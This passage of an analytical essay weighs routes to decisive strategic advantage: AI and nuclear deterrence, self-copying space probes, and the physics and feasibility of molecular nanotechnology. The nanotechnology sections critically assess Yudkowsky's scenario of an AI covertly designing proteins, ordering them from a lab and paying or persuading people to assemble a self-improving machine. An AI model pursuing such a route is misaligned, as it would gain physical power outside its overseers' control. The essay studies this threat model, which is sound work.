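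Disabling the command networks is harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, but thinks these networks are among the best protected a state has. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the country has been destroyed, so cutting communications may not stop them from firing.

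A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect missiles flying at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys, and hit the warheads. If it faces 200 warheads and stops each with a probability of 90%, about 20 will get through. For an even chance of stopping all 200, it would have to stop each one with a probability of 99.65%, assuming the failures are independent. Winter-Levy said the United States was considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect system would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as by sea.

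In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost is the main obstacle and that AI could remove it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States is already pursuing orbital interceptors in its Golden Dome programme.

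His figures support a smaller change than this. At the two launch companies he examines, research and development account for 28 to 48% of spending and administration for 21 to 22%. If AI made both free, 31 to 51% of the cost would remain, so the total would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the remaining cost, which includes materials and physical work, by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale expects some savings there, since part of that cost is engineering and the price of bought components often includes their makers' research. But a tenfold saving would only make the $10 million interceptor as expensive as the missile, and his example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold saving. The attacker could also add decoys, which are cheaper than interceptors.

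Production is therefore only part of the problem, and the experiments in the time budget may be harder, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's entire nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Building the system also takes years, during which rivals can respond. She allows that a sudden jump in AI capabilities could change the conclusion, since the argument for stable deterrence depends on rivals having time to adapt. The case for a decisive advantage is much stronger if one side gains decades of weapons research in a few months than if it holds a steady lead.

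A missile defence could start a war even if it would never have worked, because other powers that think it is nearly ready may feel pressure to strike first. *AI and nuclear risk* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that autonomous systems able to threaten second-strike forces may undermine stability. A later SIPRI report, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), adds that a state afraid of falling behind may prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed. That leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

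### Self-copying probes

Industry in space could grow far larger than industry on Earth, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could use the rest of that energy to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it can reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task people can perform can be automated. They expect self-copying machines and AI to become available "over the next few millennia", but give no date for the first working unit.

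Their probe carries a replicator weighing 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They choose this weight by analogy with living things. An acorn can weigh one gram, and it builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tons, the approximate weight of Freitas's probe.

The replicator needs a rocket to slow down when it arrives. With a nuclear fission rocket, a probe travelling at half the speed of light would weigh 35 tons at launch, more than a million times the weight of the replicator. With a fusion rocket, it could travel at 80% of the speed of light and weigh 15 tons. Large electromagnetic guns would launch the probes, so they wouldn't have to carry fuel to speed up. At these speeds, two probes per galaxy would be enough to allow for collisions with dust.

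The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose to build it by taking Mercury apart:

1. Machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. A tenth of the power throws material into space. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
3. Factories turn half the material into collectors, which takes five years.
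4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, and the machines use it to launch more material.

On their figures, the first panels supply about 3 gigawatts, enough to lift 33 kilograms a second. Five years at that rate provides material for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors. The five-year wait makes growth slow at first, but each round is hundreds of times larger than the one before. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Covering a sphere around the Sun takes about 55 doublings from the first square kilometre, an average of one every seven or eight months.

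In six hours, the finished swarm could supply enough energy to launch fusion probes to 760 million galaxies. With a 500-ton replicator, the same launch would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg call both times insignificant on a cosmic scale, which is enough for their argument. But the difference would be enormous for rivals on Earth, and it depends on a replicator that nobody has designed.

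The 31-year estimate is also optimistic because it counts the energy and material for the collectors, but not for the mines, launchers and factories, which would have to multiply at the same rate. Including the factories nearly doubled the energy payback time of Binder's solar power system. But a five-year wait for processing is very long by the standard of his designs, so better factories could save time.

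The paper's main purpose is to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, civilisations from millions of other galaxies could have reached ours already. Their absence may mean that intelligent life is very rare, or that some step is much harder than it looks. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping finds this and similar models too complicated. He replaces them with one based on how often galaxies start producing probes, how fast the probes travel and when the first ones appear. His model doesn't test whether anyone could build the probe.

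### Early claims on space

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that whoever reaches these resources first could keep them. It compares this to Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land. A country that took over the best sites in the solar system could come to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. Star systems also seem easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers might hold them indefinitely.

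This differs from an ordinary head start because there is only one Mercury, and a leader who occupied it could refuse to share. A six-month lead alone would give the leader only about 1.7 times as many collectors as a rival, if both doubled theirs every seven and a half months. The argument therefore depends on whether others accept the leader's claim to Mercury or can overturn it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that clear international law would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. For a long time they could intervene without leaving Earth, because the leader's launch sites and control centres would be on Earth too.

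The industry's present state leaves a lot of time for this. The space economy was worth $613 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026), but nobody has built a working mine or smelter beyond Earth. Only 14 organisations launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, according to the investment firm a16z. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission flew a crew around the Moon. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gave 2027 or 2028 as the planned date for a landing. China aims to land people in 2030 and plans a basic lunar station for 2035, according to the consultancy AlixPartners. These plans are for small outposts that would depend on supplies from Earth.

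Launch capacity could matter sooner for weapons than for industry in space. A country that could put far more mass into orbit than its rivals would have an advantage in deploying interceptors and satellites, and it could build them on the ground.

Industry on Earth has a long head start over industry in space. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the collectors around the Sun would take about eleven years from the first square kilometre to supply as much power as the world uses now. An industry on Earth that doubled every year would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. People use about 0.01% as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, so industry here could double up to 13 times before its power use matched that sunlight. Growth would probably have to stop earlier, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight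 falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

Beyond that point, growth would have to happen mostly in space, and the first to arrive could gain resources millions of times greater than Earth's. A commenter on the EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* expects whoever starts the first Dyson swarm to have a good chance of a decisive advantage, unless advanced AI has already settled the matter. This is a large exception, because an actor able to build a Dyson swarm before anyone could stop it would probably already dominate Earth.

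## Why molecular machines would work so fast

In theory, molecular nanotechnology would combine a bacterium's speed of replication with a factory's range of products. Bacteria can copy themselves in twenty minutes, but nobody can instruct them to build a motor, and Binder estimates that even fully automated factories, which could make almost anything, would need most of a year to double. The case for molecular nanotechnology begins with how shrinking affects a machine, which Drexler worked out in *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on machines with every atom in a planned position.

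### Shorter strokes

If a robot arm shrinks by the same factor in every dimension while the stress on its material (force per unit area) stays the same, the force it can exert falls as L², where L is the arm's length, and its mass falls as L³. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it rises as 1/L. *What can we learn from scaling*, a teaching note from the University of Basel, uses this to explain why flies are so hard to hit.

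The small arm accelerates harder, but over a shorter distance. The two effects cancel, so its tip reaches the same speed v as the large arm's tip. The number of strokes per second is then roughly

f = v ÷ L

The tip of an arm moving at one metre per second crosses 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 100 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) in a tenth of a microsecond. An arm a million times smaller can therefore make a million times as many strokes per second.

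A large machine can't make up the difference by moving faster. To complete a million one-metre strokes a second, the tip of its arm would have to travel at 1,000 kilometres per second, and the arm would tear itself apart. The tip of a 100-nm arm would need to travel at only a tenth of a metre per second, much slower than walking pace. In a 1986 comparison quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler noted that a molecular arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human one, so moving it a million times a second would be like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

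*Nanosystems* opens with machinery running at about a billion cycles a second, but its factory calculation uses about a million. Rintamaki (2024) points out this difference in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* and prefers the lower figure. He distrusts Drexler's treatment of very small parts as smooth solids, but he accepts that small machinery is fast, since the machinery in living cells is fast too.

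### Two scaling laws

A fast arm may still move very little material, so the useful measure for manufacturing is how long a machine takes to handle its own mass. People often confuse two ways of calculating this time.

One calculation assumes that the parts shrink along with the machine. A robot half as long handles parts half as long, so each part is the same fraction of the robot's mass as before. Only the number of strokes per second changes:

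output ÷ machine's mass ∝ 1/L

Suppose a metre-sized robot places a part weighing a thousandth as much as itself every ten seconds. It handles its own mass in 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A robot a millionth the length, with parts scaled to match, would do so in a hundredth of a second. The time is proportional to the robot's length L and its mass to L³, so the time rises as the cube root of the mass.

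The other calculation assumes that every machine places single molecules, whatever its own size. Shrinking the machine then helps in two ways, because the strokes come faster and each molecule is a larger share of the machine's mass:

output ÷ machine's mass ∝ 1/L × 1/L³ = 1/L⁴

*Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (Phoenix 2005), a paper for the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, applies this law to a scanning probe microscope, whose tip is fine enough to move single atoms. The microscope in the paper weighs 2 kilograms, is 10 centimetres across and places ten carbon atoms a second. A carbon atom weighs about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so the microscope would take 10²⁵ seconds to handle its own mass, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. A tool a million times smaller in each dimension would contain about 100 million atoms, place 10 million a second and finish in ten seconds.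 The paper gives 10²⁶ seconds and 100 seconds, but its inputs yield the lower figures used here.

| Effect of making the machine a million times smaller | Parts shrink too | Always single molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes per second | 10⁶ times as many | 10⁶ times as many |
| Mass moved per stroke | 10¹⁸ times less | Unchanged |
| Machine's own mass | 10¹⁸ times less | 10¹⁸ times less |
| Output relative to own mass | 10⁶ times as much | 10²⁴ times as much |

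The 1/L⁴ law explains why nobody could run a factory with today's atom-moving microscopes, and how much such tools would gain from being smaller. The 1/L law is the right one for comparing nanotechnology with conventional factories, which don't build their products one molecule at a time. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler uses it to estimate that molecular machinery could handle about a million times as much material per kilogram of machine as conventional machinery. Applying the 1/L⁴ law to this comparison would wrongly give an improvement of 10²⁴.

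Freitas proposed a related rule in 1996, that a self-copying machine works best on parts about the same size as its own. Freitas and Merkle explain that a large microscope is slow at assembling tiny parts because it has to move its whole bulk into position for each one.

### Why one arm is not enough

The self-copying machine that Drexler described in 1986 has several arms, a small computer and a device that reads instructions from a molecular tape. He estimates that it needs fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to leave a margin for error. If it places a million atoms a second, it can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy does the same, there would be 68 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

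A single machine would be almost useless, because it would take 1.6 billion years to place the roughly 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) likewise gives a figure of more than a billion years. Making a kilogram in an hour would require about 14 million billion of Drexler's machines working at once, but together they would weigh only about 280 grams.

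Living things also rely on many molecular machines working at once. A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, makes one protein at a time, but each cell has millions of ribosomes. Freitas and Merkle note that kelp can grow six inches a day.

These times depend heavily on the assumed rate of a million atoms a second. Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* assumes that a simple arm takes a million steps a second but needs 10,000 steps to place an atom and refresh its tool, so it places only 100 atoms a second. Hall's machine has 10 million atoms, a hundredth of Drexler's figure, yet it takes 28 hours to copy itself. Starting from one machine, it would take 69 days of copying to produce enough machines to together place about 7 grams of carbon an hour.

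Hall compares this with a system built from molecular mills. A mill is a miniature assembly line in which a belt carries parts past stations that each perform the same reaction every time. His mill system has 2 trillion atoms and could, in theory, copy itself in two milliseconds. A single simple arm would need over 600 years to build the first one. But if the arm and its copies spent about 20 days replicating, the resulting 131,072 machines could build it in another 42 hours. The first working machine could therefore be slow without causing a long delay, provided that somebody has already designed its successors.

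### Convergent assembly

Even with enough arms, the result would be a great many microscopic parts. Convergent assembly joins them in stages. At each stage, a machine joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, which a larger machine uses as one of its own eight. Going from a one-nanometre block to a one-metre product takes thirty stages, because doubling the width thirty times multiplies it by about a billion.

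Freitas and Merkle calculate the speed of such a factory, building on earlier work by Merkle. They assume that the last machine takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks. A machine half its size works twice as fast and needs 50 seconds, so four of these can supply all eight blocks in 100 seconds. Sixteen machines of a quarter the size can supply the four, and so on down, with no stage waiting for another. Starting empty, the factory delivers its first product after

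100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 seconds

The factory can then deliver another one-cubic-metre product every 100 seconds. Since the factory occupies 16 cubic metres, it could produce its own volume in about 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes.

The last stage takes half of the 200 seconds and the smallest machines take almost none, so their millionfold advantage doesn't carry over to the whole factory. Drexler concludes that a complete system, from raw materials to finished goods, would produce about as much for its mass as final assembly does in conventional manufacturing. That would still save a great deal of time. A car plant can assemble a car quickly only because mines, steel mills and hundreds of suppliers have already made the parts, whereas a molecular factory would do all of this in one box.

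Larger factories would also copy themselves more slowly. Adding a stage to double the width of the product makes the factory eight times as heavy but increases its output only four times, so copying takes twice as long. Freitas and Merkle reproduce Hall's proof that copying time grows with the cube root of mass for every factory of this kind if each stage is a scale model of the next. A factory 1,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long, compared with 5.6 times as long on the trend line for organisms. An owner in a hurry might therefore multiply small factories first and build large ones last.

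### Two factory designs

Drexler's factory in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram. A solution of small organic molecules flows in, and sorting devices select the right ones and orient them. Mills assemble them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and robot arms of increasing size join the blocks. The whole process has ten stages. The factory makes a one-kilogram product in about an hour, so it could copy itself in that time. As Freitas and Merkle point out, this holds only if it can make every component it contains.

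Phoenix deliberately made his 2003 factory design more primitive, to show that someone who already had one working molecular fabricator could design the rest with ordinary engineering. Each fabricator would make a 200-nm cube, and 19 rounds of joining would produce a cube 10.5 centimetres wide. The factory would fit on a table, weigh 10 kilograms or less and make 4 kilograms of diamond-like material in three hours. Because it is much larger than its product, it would build a copy of itself folded flat, which would then open out. Phoenix estimates that copying would take 15 hours or more.

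| Design | Size | Time to copy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hall's mill system | 2 trillion atoms | 2 milliseconds |
| Drexler's machine of 1986 | 1 billion atoms | 17 minutes |
| Freitas and Merkle's factory | 16 cubic metres | 27 minutes |
| Drexler's factory of 1992 | 1 kg | 1 hour |
| Phoenix's factory of 2003 | 10 kg or less | 15 hours |
| Hall's simple arm | 10 million atoms | 28 hours |

Nobody has built any of these designs. The slowest would take 50 million times as long to double as the fastest, and size has little to do with how they rank. The designs rest on very different assumptions about how many steps it takes to place an atom and how specialised each machine is. Anyone who claims that nanotechnology would double in an hour should therefore be able to say which design they mean.

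### What sets nanotechnology apart

Five properties make nanotechnology unusual among the routes to a decisive advantage: short cycles, fast self-copying, common raw materials, a small starting mass, and motion on a timescale closer to computers' than to human industry's. Large machines can't have cycles this short, for the reasons already given, but the other four properties need a closer comparison.

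Some large machines process their own mass quickly. Phoenix notes that an inkjet printer prints its own weight in ink in about 10,000 seconds, less time than his factory would need. But the ink arrives ready-made, and the printer doesn't copy itself, which is much harder. A copying time of one hour is about 8,000 times shorter than Binder's 11 months for automated industry. It is also far shorter than the 16 days for his solar system, although molecular factories that had to build their own power supply would slow to a similar pace.

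The raw materials help mainly because there are so few of them. An industry that runs on steel, copper and silicon needs separate mines and smelters for each, and all of them have to double together. Phoenix's factory would make its frame, its robots and even its computers largely from the same diamond-like material. NASA's lunar factory, by contrast, needed seven tons of separate equipment just for microchips. Carbon isn't special in itself, since trees are also largely carbon and Binder's solar film is mostly plastic.

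The starting mass could be tiny. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that the smallest computer-controlled assembler with two arms would have about 86 million atoms and fit in a cube 88 nm wide. Turning one of these into a kilogram of machines would take about 59 doublings. That is about 16 hours at 17 minutes per doubling, more than two months at Hall's 28 hours, and 59 years at the one year in NASA's plan. A machine this small would at least be easier to hide than a 100-ton factory.

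To Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human, a robot arm movement that took one second would seem to take more than 11 days. A molecular arm with a one-microsecond cycle would seem to take one second, so the mind could watch each movement and correct the next. But the hour that Drexler's factory needs to make a product would seem like 114 years. *Looking Forward*, a popular account by Drexler and co-authors, describes a factory "a million times smaller and working a million times faster". That is a fair description of the individual machines, but not of how long the owner waits for a finished product.

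### Heat, friction and wear

The scaling that makes small machines fast also makes them hot. Power is force times speed, so it falls as L², while volume falls as L³. Power per unit of volume therefore rises as 1/L, so a box packed with machines a million times smaller would handle a million times as much power.

Drexler's components include a mechanical computer that works by sliding rods. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that one of these computers, in a cube 400 nm wide, would use about 60 billionths of a watt. A cubic centimetre of them would give off about a million watts of heat. Drexler's best cooling system, which carries away heat with tiny capsules of ice in a liquid, could remove only about 100,000 watts from the same volume, so the computers would have to run more slowly or sit further apart.

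Drexler's factory avoids the problem by being less dense, and gives off only about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as a small electric heater. But if the number of factories doubled every hour, starting from one, then after 34 hours they would together give off heat as fast as the world now uses energy.

Friction adds to the heat, and Drexler may have underestimated how much. Rintamaki reports that later studies of mechanical computers found more kinds of friction than Drexler had allowed for, and that friction in such machines is still poorly understood. Rintamaki thinks that if factories can't double in about an hour, the most likely reason is that losses in motors, gearboxes and other parts add up. These losses would slow the machines rather than stop them. For example, if drag is proportional to speed, running at half speed halves the output but cuts the heat from friction to a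 quarter.

Wear could be a more serious problem. *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, a teaching page from Union College, lists a machine's wear life as proportional to L. A bearing that lasts a year would last about 30 seconds if it were a million times smaller, far too short for Drexler's 1986 machine to copy itself. But the law assumes that surfaces wear away smoothly, as they do in large machines, and the same page says that friction works differently at the scale of atoms. *Nanosystems* describes diamond-like mechanisms that run for years at a billion cycles a second. Experiments on real bearings will have to show how long they last.

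### Errors and supplies

Heat keeps atoms in constant motion, so an arm might misplace one. Drexler calculates that a stiff enough part would typically stray by 0.014 nm at room temperature, about a tenth of what assembly can tolerate. Large deviations would be so rare that only about one operation in 10¹⁵ would fail.

At that rate, about one in a million copies of the billion-atom machine would have an atom out of place. If the true rate were one in a billion, most copies would have at least one misplaced atom. Even at Drexler's rate, a kilogram product would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms, so large products would have to work despite some faults. Phoenix suggests adding one spare to every eight devices. The group of nine is then more reliable than a single device, as long as each device has less than a 3% chance of failing over a given period.

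Natural radiation would also damage the machines. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* estimates that the motors needed for one watt of mechanical power might take a damaging hit every few days. Spare parts help if a damaged part stops working immediately. Drexler generally assumes that it will, but Rintamaki suspects that some faults would develop slowly and be harder to detect.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council report, reviewed these designs and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. Experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key steps. Drexler's figures are therefore calculated targets, and a copying time based on them is no more reliable than the least certain figure.

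Finally, the arms need a constant supply of the right molecules. The fastest enzymes process about a million molecules a second, and Phoenix's ten-second tool would need ten times that. The supply has to be pure, because a stray molecule could ruin a tool or jam a mill. Hall expects attempts to get copying times far below two milliseconds to fail because nobody could deliver materials, energy and instructions fast enough. Even at two milliseconds, one gram of his mills would consume half a kilogram of purified molecules every second. If the mills produced as much heat per kilogram of product as Drexler's factory, that gram would give off about two million watts.

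## Whether and how soon molecular nanotechnology could be built

A factory's copying time doesn't include the design work and experiments needed to build the first one, so a factory that copies itself in an hour could still be a century away. Even Hall's simple arm, which would take 28 hours to copy itself, would multiply a billionfold in 35 days. If the first machine takes ten years to develop, faster copying would barely shorten the total time. The dispute about nanotechnology is therefore mostly about whether anyone can build the first machine, and how long an AI would need to do it.

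### What living cells prove

Another name for molecular nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM). People often mix up three levels of it:

- Core APM: molecular machines join small molecules into useful products in which every atom has a planned place.
- Complex APM: many very stiff machines do this in a vacuum, at high speed, and pass their products to larger and larger machines.
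- Consequential APM: a complex system makes a wide range of high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and turns out its own mass in products within three days.

Every living cell contains core APM. Its ribosomes join amino acids into proteins in the order that the cell's genes specify. Nobody has found or built an example of the other two levels. Ribosomes are weak evidence that Drexler's one-hour factory could be built, because the factory would need stiff machines working in a vacuum, while a cell's machines are soft and work in water, where materials mostly reach them by chance.

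Consequential APM could be much slower than Drexler's factory and still matter. A system that barely met the three-day standard and could make all its own parts would double in about three days. That is about five times as fast as Binder's solar power system, at least until the machines needed a large power supply of their own.

Sceptics and believers in molecular nanotechnology partly agree about what is possible. In one online debate, a sceptical computational physicist and an opponent who expected superintelligent AI soon both thought it about 95% likely or more that artificial self-copying machines could outdo bacteria. They disagreed about diamond-like machines, which the opponent gave about an 80% chance of being possible and the physicist gave at most 10%.

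### The protein route

Yudkowsky's week-long path to nanotechnology starts with an AI that can predict how proteins fold. The AI designs proteins that will assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine, orders them from a commercial laboratory, and persuades or pays someone to combine them. That machine builds a better one, and the process repeats until the AI has Drexler's technology.

He and Soares make a fuller case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They point out that ribosomes are general-purpose factories, nearly the same in porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria, and that the proteins they make can help form other materials, such as bone and wood. They conclude that proteins could almost certainly form tiny arms that place individual atoms, and that an AI could use such arms to make stronger machines.

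Yudkowsky and Soares argue that animals could lack such arms even if they are possible, because evolution can only keep changes that are useful straight away, and a partly formed arm could not place atoms. If an improvement needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Engineers, by contrast, can put all the parts together at once. The freely rotating wheel is a simple invention, but they know of only three cases in which it evolved, all of them molecular motors.

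Yudkowsky and Soares also think evolution favoured weak materials. The forces that hold a protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps thousands of times weaker. A small mutation is therefore more likely to alter a protein slightly than to ruin it. Engineers do not need weak materials. In 1998 Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell on paper, with a diamond or sapphire tank holding gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. He calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that building one would be harder than designing it.

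This explains well why nature's failure to produce stiff molecular machines is little evidence about whether they are possible, but it is less helpful about how to get from soft machines to stiff ones. A protein arm bends, water molecules constantly jostle it, and the surrounding water would react with many of the tools that a stiff machine needs. At some point the work has to move into a vacuum or some other protected space, and the supplement has no worked design for that step. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence could manage it, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and doubt that testing would take very long. They acknowledge that the first AIs smarter than people might not succeed.

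### Placing atoms by machine

Another route avoids proteins by placing atoms with a scanning probe microscope in a vacuum. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that this could never build much. He said the tool's "fat fingers" would be too big for the space where the reaction happens, and its "sticky fingers" would not let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a reaction needs only about three atoms in that space, not the ten or so that Smalley assumed.

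Early experiments supported Drexler's basic point that individual atoms can be moved and placed. In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a metal surface. In 2003, a Japanese group used purely mechanical force to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back. Rintamaki describes the years that followed as something of a dark age for experiments. Freitas and Merkle, who hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, led a project whose published work was nearly all theoretical. Its one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images. Diamond is so hard that it damages the microscope's tip, and each time the team had to move the tip to a metal sample to repair it. The team then switched to silicon.

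In 2023 sceptics could still say that nobody had mechanically placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond, and that still seems to be true. But researchers have made progress on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed carbon atoms on it in pairs, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They work for CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle.

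In their method, molecules that each carry two carbon atoms stand upright on a silicon surface at four degrees above absolute zero. A microscope moves a flat silicon chip towards one of the molecules until the carbon bonds to a prepared spot on the chip. When the chip moves away, the molecule usually releases the carbon, which stays on the chip. The first placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), so the "sticky fingers" objection is no longer serious for at least this one reaction. The team made an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also added new pairs to earlier ones to form chains of four carbon atoms, which nobody had reported before.

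Building two such chains side by side takes four placements, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance that all four work is about 70%. If each placement had a 93% chance of success, a hundred in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms. Placing them two at a time, with an even chance of making no mistakes, would require a failure rate of about one in three million per placement. Correcting mistakes would make the task easier, and the same company has taken a first step towards this. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind.

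The method is also slow and far from self-replication. The team takes a new image after each small approach, and each molecule delivers its carbon only once. Chemists make the molecules by ordinary synthesis, and the microscope can't build another microscope. Rintamaki lists five milestones on the way to a working technology, and most have not been reached.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
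| Placing atoms by mechanical force | Done, on silicon |
| Building three-dimensional structures | Barely begun, with chains of four carbon atoms |
| Building a working electric motor | Not done |
| Building an assembler | Not done |
| Making an object large enough to see | Not done |

Progress since 1990 has been slow, but very few people have worked on the problem, so this is weak evidence about what a large project could do, particularly one with AIs to run the microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory had an AI system that could move individual molecules into place.

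### Whether simulation can replace experiment

An AI could save years if it could test its designs on a computer, but critics reply that accurate simulation takes too much computing. The equations that govern atoms are known, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles. With a common approximation, the computing required rises as the cube of the number of atoms, so a system twice as large takes eight times as much. In its standard form, that approximation also misses the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, which affects how parts slide and stick. Researchers can add a correction, but they need experiments to know how far to trust it.

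In one simulation from the project led by Freitas and Merkle, a tool meant to place carbon on a diamond surface failed in four out of five attempts. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same kind of tool succeeded every time. Nobody has done the experiment that would show which simulation was right.

The experiments on silicon give some support to both sides. The tool usually released the carbon to the chip, although Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was about 1% stronger than its bond to the chip. A fuller simulation of the whole movement agrees with the experiment, but this agreement is less impressive because the result was already known.

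Blue and colleagues correctly predicted that a redesigned tool would pull silicon atoms out of the surface instead of leaving carbon there. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which made the critical bond about 5% stronger, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, whereas the old one had left carbon behind in about half of its attempts on bare silicon. An AI may therefore not need to predict every reaction precisely if it can choose reactions with a wide margin for error.

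Yudkowsky says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He thought this was the hardest step in his scenario for how an AI could build nanotechnology, and argued only that an AI could find special proteins that fold predictably. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most natural proteins well, though it was nowhere near a superintelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that his critics' reasoning would have ruled out something that soon happened.

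That is a good reason to doubt claims that a problem is permanently beyond AI. It is weaker support for the rest of the route, because AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. No such collection exists for stiff molecular machines. An AI could train a model on the little data available, but it would have trouble telling whether the model was right about machines unlike any that people have tested, so it might have to collect the data first.

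### From a binding protein to a machine

General-purpose AI can now design proteins too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to five targets. Specialised models then generated the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. A partner company made and tested 322 proteins, of which 35 (about 11%) bound to their target.

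At least one design worked for each target. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reached 19% in its original tests, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes, though the two models were tested separately, so the results are only roughly comparable. The AI did much better when it started from something that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions (70%) bound.

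OpenAI's tests did not establish whether the new proteins would be stable, bind only to their targets, or do anything useful once attached. A binding protein only has to fit its target and stay there, while a machine that builds things has to hold a part in the right position, make a bond, let go and return to its starting state, thousands of times. The machine also needs a source of energy and a way to follow instructions.

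Natural proteins can do all of this, but most such machines are far larger than a binder. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. ATP synthase, a rotating motor that helps supply cells with energy, consists of 29 protein chains. A ribosome has more than 100,000 atoms and still can't reproduce on its own, because it needs the rest of the cell to supply materials, energy and instructions. A machine that builds machines must either have its own way to supply these or get them from people.

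OpenAI's results are therefore solid evidence for the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario, designing proteins that attach to each other as planned, but they provide very little evidence about the later steps.

### How many tests an AI would need

An AI that can test each protein separately can tolerate many failed designs, though some critics think the scenario requires it to get everything right the first time. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins, and each design has an 11% chance of working, as OpenAI's binders did. The chance that the first ten designs all work is about one in four billion. With separate tests, the AI needs only about 92 designs on average to find ten that work, less than a third of the number OpenAI's partner tested in one experiment.

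The arithmetic is much less favourable for faults that appear only when the parts are put together, because each requires a new round of building and testing, and the rounds must happen one after another. A defender of the scenario imagined 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years with almost no experiments, and gave them a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. A critic replied that a billion years of thought wouldn't tell them how many fingers someone was holding up behind their back. The comparison is too harsh where known physics narrows the possibilities, but fair for effects that nobody has measured.

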